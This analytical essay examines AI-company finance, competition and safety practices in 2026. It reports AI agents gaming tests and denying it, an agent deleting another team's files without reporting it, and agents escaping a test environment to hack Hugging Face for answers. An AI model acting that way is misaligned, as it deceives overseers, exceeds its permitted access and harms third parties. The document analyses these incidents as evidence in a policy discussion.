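In 2026 lenders began to distinguish sharply between AI borrowers. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, pays about 7% on most of its existing debt, because customers with high credit ratings have signed contracts to rent the chips. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). At 15%, the yearly payment on the hypothetical $45 billion would rise from $11.3 billion to $13.4 billion if repaid over five years, or from $5.3 billion to $7.7 billion if repaid over 15.

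Issuance of AI-related bonds fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, Mills (2026) reports in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. One month is weak evidence that lenders no longer want to finance AI. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Morgan Stanley called the fall a pause and attributed it to heavy borrowing earlier in the year, opposition to new data centres and rising interest rates. Companies issued $466 billion of these bonds in the first nine months of the year, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025.

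Ma cites Bank of America analysts who said that large companies with high credit ratings could still borrow easily. Feeley argues that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay them from income that doesn't depend on the price of computing power. SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, borrowed $40 billion for AI chips. If Feeley is right, lenders favor AI companies that have another business. A company with mediocre models and a profitable satellite network may then borrow at lower interest rates than a company that has better models but sells only AI.

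Income from another business can fund AI spending only up to a point. Meta earns a great deal from advertising, yet the rating agency S&P lowered Meta's credit outlook to negative because the company was spending more cash than it took in. Meta planned to raise $95 billion from shareholders. A committee of its board accepted that Meta had enough money for the time being, but wanted to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If other companies reason the same way, they will raise money before they need it, and capital will become scarce sooner.

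### Whether power bought the lead

The companies with the most electricity and money do not always have the best models or the most customers, and SpaceX is the clearest example. xAI built two enormous data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Anthropic now rents capacity in both, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. In November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said its forthcoming Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

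Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve its customers, so it rented computing power from SpaceX, which had electricity and chips but too few customers for its own models. SpaceX did well out of this, so the market did reward energy capture, but through rent rather than a lead in AI. The arrangement also gives SpaceX leverage over its competitor. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that one of the contracts runs until May 2029, but that either side can end it after a short initial period. The notice period is 90 days, while Anthropic normally orders computing power 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

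OpenAI's experience also suggests that having more electricity isn't enough to keep a company ahead. It had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to Anthropic's 1.4, but then fell behind in revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. OpenAI has since shifted toward businesses too, and now makes most of its sales to them, so part of what made Anthropic successful may be spreading by imitation.

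Among AI companies with enormous resources, the amount each one spends is a poor guide to how its models rank. Google has its own chips and data centres, and in June 2026 it planned to raise another $80 billion. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although a Google model had been first on the same index three weeks earlier. Meta also spends heavily but had no model in the top three.

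American export controls reduce Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

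Raschka's figure of three months measures how quickly other developers can catch up with the leader. The gap is smaller than one would expect if money and electricity were decisive, but it doesn't show how much a company would have to spend to take the lead. Following usually costs less than leading, because the leader has already shown what works and a follower can train on the answers of the leader's model. The figure also doesn't measure revenue, and a developer that gives its model away may earn little from being close behind.

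Computing power is still a necessary input. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold and its spending on computing grew threefold. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose by only about a fifth, so it could hardly have grown this much with the computing power it had in January. But the need for computing power determines which companies grow only if some of them can't get it, and so far a company with customers and credit has been able to rent it. Anthropic had to be able to pay for power but didn't need to own power stations, and it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

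### Copying the visible winners

Companies may also spend heavily on AI because they have seen others succeed by doing so. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that choose between a safe project and a risky one by looking at how other firms' projects turned out. Successes are more visible than failures, and the firms don't fully allow for this, so the risky project can spread even if it earns less on average.

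For example, suppose 100 firms each put $1 billion into a risky project. Five get back $12 billion each and the other 95 get nothing, so the average return is 60 cents per dollar. A safe project returns $1.10 per dollar. An observer who hears of all five successes but only ten of the failures will think the risky project returns $4 per dollar. An observer who hears of all the successes and half the failures will still estimate about $1.14 and choose the risky project. The estimate for the safe project isn't inflated in this way, because its results hardly vary and it has no failures to miss.

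Unlike the noisy selection that Denrell and colleagues simulated, this can happen without any firm closing, and the firms that copy the risky project may be worse off. Their error comes from which results they see.

AI companies seem exposed to this error. A developer rarely announces that an expensive training run produced a poor model, but a share sale at a $1.5 trillion valuation is public. According to Mills, the research firm Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then. If that is right, the average investment will do much worse than the famous ones. The revenue forecast may well be too low, since the two largest independent developers each grew by almost half in a single quarter. Some of the infrastructure will also still be earning money after 2030.

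Lenders are harder to mislead than Hirshleifer and Plotkin's firms, because bond prices are public and fall as soon as a borrower has trouble. CoreWeave's troubles were widely reported within days. The bias is probably stronger among managers deciding whether to copy a rival's strategy, since nobody publishes a price for an abandoned project.

### What lasts

A technical lead of three months is much shorter than the contracts a company signs to support it. A five-year equipment lease lasts 20 times as long, and a 20-year power contract 80 times as long. A company that leads today is committing to payments that will continue through many changes of leader.

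Short leads also explain why Anthropic's profit is so small relative to its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to research and development. If Anthropic had stopped all research, its computing bill would have been under $3 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. It would have been very profitable for a few months, until models that anyone can download caught up. Much of its research spending is therefore closer to maintaining its current business than to expanding it.

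Sites with a power connection keep their value longer than chips or models. Feeley expects that when indebted data-centre companies fail, most of what their lenders recover will come from those sites, which financially stronger companies will buy at a discount. A site can therefore outlast its first owner. Scale helps because a large company with cash in a bad year can buy assets that others built with borrowed money.

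By early December 2026 there had been few outright failures. None of the leading AI developers had gone bankrupt, and trouble among data-centre companies had mostly meant falling prices and cancelled plans. About $18 billion of bank loans for a campus that Oracle is to use had lost enough value for traders to class them as stressed, and Firmus, which rents out AI computing power, had shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Debt from a data-centre deal linked to the trading firm Jane Street had also lost favour, as Campbell reports in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*.

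Some smaller AI companies have failed. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make apps easy to build, had raised more than $450 million, mostly from shareholders. In 2025 it admitted that its sales were much lower than it had reported. A lender with far less at stake than the shareholders determined when the company closed by taking $37 million from its accounts. Builder.ai could no longer pay its staff and entered insolvency.

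More often, a larger company has absorbed a struggling or promising start-up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid to use its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI the same year. In 2025 Google hired the head of Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, along with some of its researchers. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

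Gartner predicts that more than 80% of companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power will stop operating independently by 2030. That would be a loss of about a third of them each year, compared with under 6% for listed companies in general. But if most of them sell themselves to larger firms, their sites and staff will carry on under new owners.

These absorptions make failures harder to see, because a start-up that is running out of money can announce a deal instead of a closure. They also make it harder to tell what the market has selected against. Inflection lost most of its staff, but its technical knowledge survived because its engineers took their skills to Microsoft. A start-up's habits of testing and caution are less likely to survive such a move, because the people who had them no longer decide when a product is ready.

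## 2024 to 2026: safety, ownership and government among AI companies

No leading AI developer has failed, so researchers cannot compare the safety practices of surviving companies with those of failed ones. They can still ask whether the companies became less careful as competition grew, and whether the more careful ones lost customers or capital.

### Weakened commitments

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy for handling catastrophic risks from its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed the safeguards a model would need once it reached certain abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing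 ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

OpenAI had loosened its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, make the adjustment public, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

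Anthropic's promise had contained a similar exception since 2024, in a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent safeguards (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Few readers seem to have noticed it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded in 2026 that it had broken its word, and that they now expect it to stop its safety efforts wherever these would interfere much with its business.

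Anthropic kept its cheaper precautions and gave up its commitment to the expensive ones. It still has the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic (2026) says it built at reasonable cost. Protecting its models from theft by foreign governments would cost far more, and Anthropic now recommends this protection for the whole industry instead of committing to it. One would expect this if competition limits how much a company can spend on safety.

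Anthropic's policy change is weaker evidence that the market selects against care. The company made the change while its revenue was growing many times over, so its managers were responding to an expected loss rather than an actual one. A company also has a motive to blame its competitors for its own decisions. Williams and Freund mention another reason the old policy may have worked badly. Admitting that a model had reached a new level would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

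Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed training its next model for safety reasons. A company's written commitments are therefore only a rough guide to how careful it will be.

The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives co-opted both companies. They may be right, but selection could make it look that way even if no founder changed. A laboratory that refused investors' money in 2021 could not have paid for the models of 2026, so today's leading laboratories would all be ones that were willing to take it.

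### Safety scores and sales

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has made AI safer. Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as intended. Rinehart's evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic situations to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a separate model scores the results. Scores for bad behaviour fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though not at xAI. Rinehart attributes the improvement to the pressure to release new models, which gave developers a strong reason to build better alignment tools.

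The scores show that behaviour improved on this test, but not that competition caused the improvement, since xAI was competing too. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri because it gave his team a number to improve. When developers work to improve a score, it may improve faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue after the next jump in ability.

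Outside tests have had mixed results. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they fool the scoring system or overstep their limits instead of doing the work properly. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

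| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two largest independent developers by revenue, while SpaceX has few customers for its own models. If the market were punishing honest models, we would expect the developers with the most revenue to make models that cheat more than their rivals' models.

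But these results cover only seven developers, too few to tell whether honesty helped the leaders sell. Even if honesty had nothing to do with sales, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that the two developers that sell most were also the two whose models cheat least. Chance is a smaller problem than how much OpenAI and Anthropic have in common. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies can afford large teams to study how their models misbehave, so their models' honesty may be a result of the companies' success.

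Google's two models come from the same company, with the same owners and access to capital, yet one cheats almost eight times as often as the other, so one can't safely treat a model's cheating rate as a trait of the company. Customers had also chosen their suppliers long before Gray Swan published anything, so its findings couldn't have guided those choices. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though its best model in this test cheats about five times as often as OpenAI's.

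### Harm that customers notice

An agent that cheats is a bad product. If a customer gives an agent 20 tasks a week like Gray Swan's, and cheating on one task is independent of cheating on the others, an agent that cheats on 4.1% of tasks will cheat at least once in 57% of weeks. One that cheats on 0.8% will do so in 15% of weeks. Customers who check the work will soon notice the difference, so a company can gain sales by reducing cheating even if nobody involved cares about safety. Rinehart's argument is most plausible here.

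Other harms fall on people who are not customers. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attack gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Almost no customers benefit from a lower rate, and the safeguards may block some customers' harmless questions about chemistry. Visibility to the people at risk and repeat purchase, two of the four conditions under which safety pays, do not help here. The other two are liability and the developer's expectation that it will still be in business when a claim is made.

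One of Gray Swan's examples falls in between. An agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The team that gave the order got the space it wanted. If both teams work for the same company, that company bears the loss and may change its supplier. Otherwise, the customer has little reason to complain.

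The clearest case of harm to outsiders came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% that quarter. It might have risen further without the breach, but there is no sign that customers left in large numbers. Managers decided to pause training, and it is hard to see what in the market would have forced them to.

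### Forces other than selection

Even if caring about outsiders did put companies at a disadvantage in the market, other forces would also affect what they do. Penrose objected in 1952 that the people who run firms have their own purposes and may change their surroundings. Some forces weaken selection, so a company can do worse than its rivals and stay in business. Others change which behaviour earns money. A third kind overrides selection, because somebody decides the outcome directly.

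| Force | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Market power, cash reserves and subsidies | Weaken selection by customers and investors |
| Control by founders or a trust | Weakens selection by shareholders |
| Liability, disclosure laws and government purchasing | Change what is rewarded |
| A company's decision to hold back a model | Overrides selection until the company can no longer afford it |
| Enforced agreements, legal bans and nationalisation | Override selection for the companies they cover |

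Weaker market selection protects careless companies as much as careful ones. SpaceX, for example, can use income from rockets and satellites to keep developing Grok, even if Grok often cheats and few people pay for it.

### Market power and reserves

AI companies' freedom to act depends partly on how easily others can copy them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI companies have little lasting protection from competitors. Although training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, matching it six months later is cheap. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so having more users no longer gives a company a decisive advantage in data.

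Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power may be useful, because companies will not pay for innovation if competitors immediately take away the profit. The same is probably true of safety research. A developer that only covers its costs can't afford a team to work for years on a problem customers haven't noticed.

Reserves can pay for such work even without market power. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share sale, about $203 billion together, would cover nearly three years of its computing contracts at the coming year's rate, even with no sales. But its payments will grow, and investors supplied the money because they expected growth. Reserves can therefore carry a company through a slow year, but not through growing more slowly than its competitors indefinitely.

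### Who controls the company

Anthropic's ownership structure makes it unusually hard for shareholders to punish its managers. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. They have each promised to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

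Shareholders who think Anthropic is too cautious can therefore sell their shares but can't replace the people in charge. If they sell, the share price falls, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company that needs no new money can ignore this for years, but Anthropic may need more because of its computing contracts. Its ownership is protected, like that of the Danish foundation-owned companies, but it doesn't have their low debt.

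The founders have not yet had to share control to raise capital, because investors bought the shares anyway. Owners of an attractive enough company can set their own terms, so the objection that owners need capital applies mainly to companies that investors already doubt.

Founder control also protects whatever the founders want. Musk's SpaceX produced Grok 4.7, which cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic are both in theory bound to put their missions before profit, but say nobody really thinks they operate that way. That is too sweeping, since both companies held back models in autumn 2026. But neither a trust nor a controlling share can make a company careful if the people in charge are not.

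### Holding back a model

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and worse at staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

This may have been deliberate restraint, but it may also have been ordinary quality control, since business customers do not want an agent that deceives them. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, so the company gave up a few weeks of sales and got a better product. Such a decision overrides market selection only if the company would have earned more by releasing the withheld model.

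Anthropic's delay is a better example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

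The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its research, and when training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

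Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose six weeks of its lead over a competitor while dangerous AI is postponed by only a few days. That would be a poor trade if the aim were delay, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer, and neither figure measures whether the extra weeks did that. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

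Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If this continued for years, it would delay progress more than the postponed training run does, because the wait would recur with every model. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because the two sets of estimates are not independent, their rough agreement adds little confidence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the promise to braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 near a cliff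 in thick fog.

The objection to relying on restraint is that it costs a company revenue. Suppose that all of Anthropic's growth came from new models and that the six-week delay set this growth back by the full six weeks. At its recent growth rate of 47% a quarter, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. If OpenAI grew at the same rate without a delay, Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would fall from 63% to 59%. Four such delays would reduce it to 46%.

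These are upper estimates, because Anthropic kept working and could still sell its existing models. They suggest that a leading company can delay once without losing its lead, but would lose it by delaying regularly while competitors did not. The objection does not apply if the delay improves the product, as it may have done at OpenAI, or if competitors slow down by the same amount.

Investors did not punish the delay at first. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, after dipping below the IPO price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei published proposals for new laws at the same time. Investors may also have thought the delay too small to matter.

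Amodei argues that care can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, engineers reward care that customers ignore, and companies competing for staff copy it. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company, but it fits the record of safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months, and by 2026 eleven other companies had done so.

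Imitation can also weaken safety policies. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### Agreements between companies

If restraint hurts a company only when it acts alone, companies could agree to hold back together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down at once.

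This would be a way out of the prisoner's dilemma that Bova and colleagues described, but each company would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs a way to detect violations. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

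Choosing what to verify is difficult. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could meet such a limit and still race to improve their models in later stages of training.

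Inspectors with broad access might work better than a single number. Amodei wants every leading developer to admit outside evaluators who can see roughly what employees see, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such access would help detect hidden training runs and weak safeguards, but not at companies that never joined.

Companies may also use an agreement to be less careful. German carmakers, for example, agreed on smaller tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid, at the expense of air quality. Competition law often forbids such agreements for good reason, so companies that want to slow down together may need a government's permission.

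### Laws and lobbying

A law can replace a company's promise with an obligation that its competitors share. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These rules drew on the companies' voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the European law, while the company's older policy can go further than the law requires.

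Disclosure rules change what the market rewards only if someone acts on the information. A business customer might avoid a developer with weak safeguards, and an insurer might charge it more. The rules do little to stop a company that publishes a poor safety plan and loses no sales. Liability would do more to reduce harm to third parties.

Amodei's most ambitious proposals go beyond changing rewards. He wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help build the next one. If the government could detect violations, either rule would override market selection, because a company could not gain an advantage by ignoring it.

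Companies try to shape such rules, and a developer that helps write the law may write it to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. But he points out that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is winning.

The suspicion is reasonable for some rules. A large company can pay for audits and lawyers that would bankrupt a start-up, so costly paperwork could protect it from new competitors. The suspicion is less reasonable for the waiting period, which would apply to models significantly beyond existing ones and so would slow the leader more than followers who were only catching up.

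Once a rule is in force, it covers companies that would never have made voluntary promises, including those that lobbied against it. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for strong regulation, because a company that would lose ground by being careful alone has the most to gain from a rule that makes its rivals careful too.

Delay may be the more serious weakness. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a rule takes two years to pass, the leading AI model will have changed many times by then. A law could reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the technical requirements, but companies would then lobby the regulator.

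### Government money and nationalisation

Governments also influence AI companies by buying from them and supporting them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that American policy treats AI as a strategic priority and so helps the biggest developers grow. In April 2025, for example, the Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data-centre construction. The institute warns that such support could make AI companies too big to fail.

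A subsidy weakens market selection by sustaining companies that customers and investors might abandon. If the government supports whichever company can build the largest data centre soonest, it also selects for speed and scale, and a company that stops to test its models may not receive support.

Government purchasing works in a similar way, but its effect depends more on the terms. An agency that bought only independently tested models would make safety profitable, at least for companies that wanted its business. An army that preferred suppliers with the fewest restrictions would make safety less profitable. Neither has much power over a company that can easily find other customers, and Anthropic had more demand in 2026 than it could serve.

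Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. It would run their research as national laboratories and their computing as a public utility, like water or electricity. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Without shareholders to satisfy, the laboratories could share their work and stop duplicating each other's training runs.

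Their proposal depended on the companies failing, but Anthropic's valuation, at least, has risen since August. A government could still buy a successful company, but one valued near $1.5 trillion would be very expensive. Public ownership would end selection by investors, but it would not determine the new owners' goals. A government that feared falling behind another country might push its laboratory harder than shareholders would.

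### Rivals abroad

International rivalry limits what any one government can do. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, developers beyond the reach of American law may take the lead. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

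The length of a country's lead roughly indicates how much it can slow down alone. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, as in Raschka's estimate for open-weight models, and the follower keeps its present speed. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader slows by a tenth, catching up takes 30 months. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. At half speed, the leader would lose even a twelve-month lead in two years.

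The calculation assumes that followers don't depend on the leader. In practice they copy a good deal from it, so they would probably slow down if it did, and a country could hold back for longer than these figures suggest. Better protection against theft would also help, because followers could copy less. It is one of the few precautions that a government in a race has its own reasons to want.

Foreign competition is a weaker objection to precautions that barely slow development. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't give a Chinese developer time to catch up, and neither does a rule that makes a company pay for damage its AI agents cause. The objection is strongest against long pauses, which only an international agreement could make safe for the countries that observed them. Violations would be hard to detect, as they would be under an agreement between companies, and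 military power would be at stake as well as profits.
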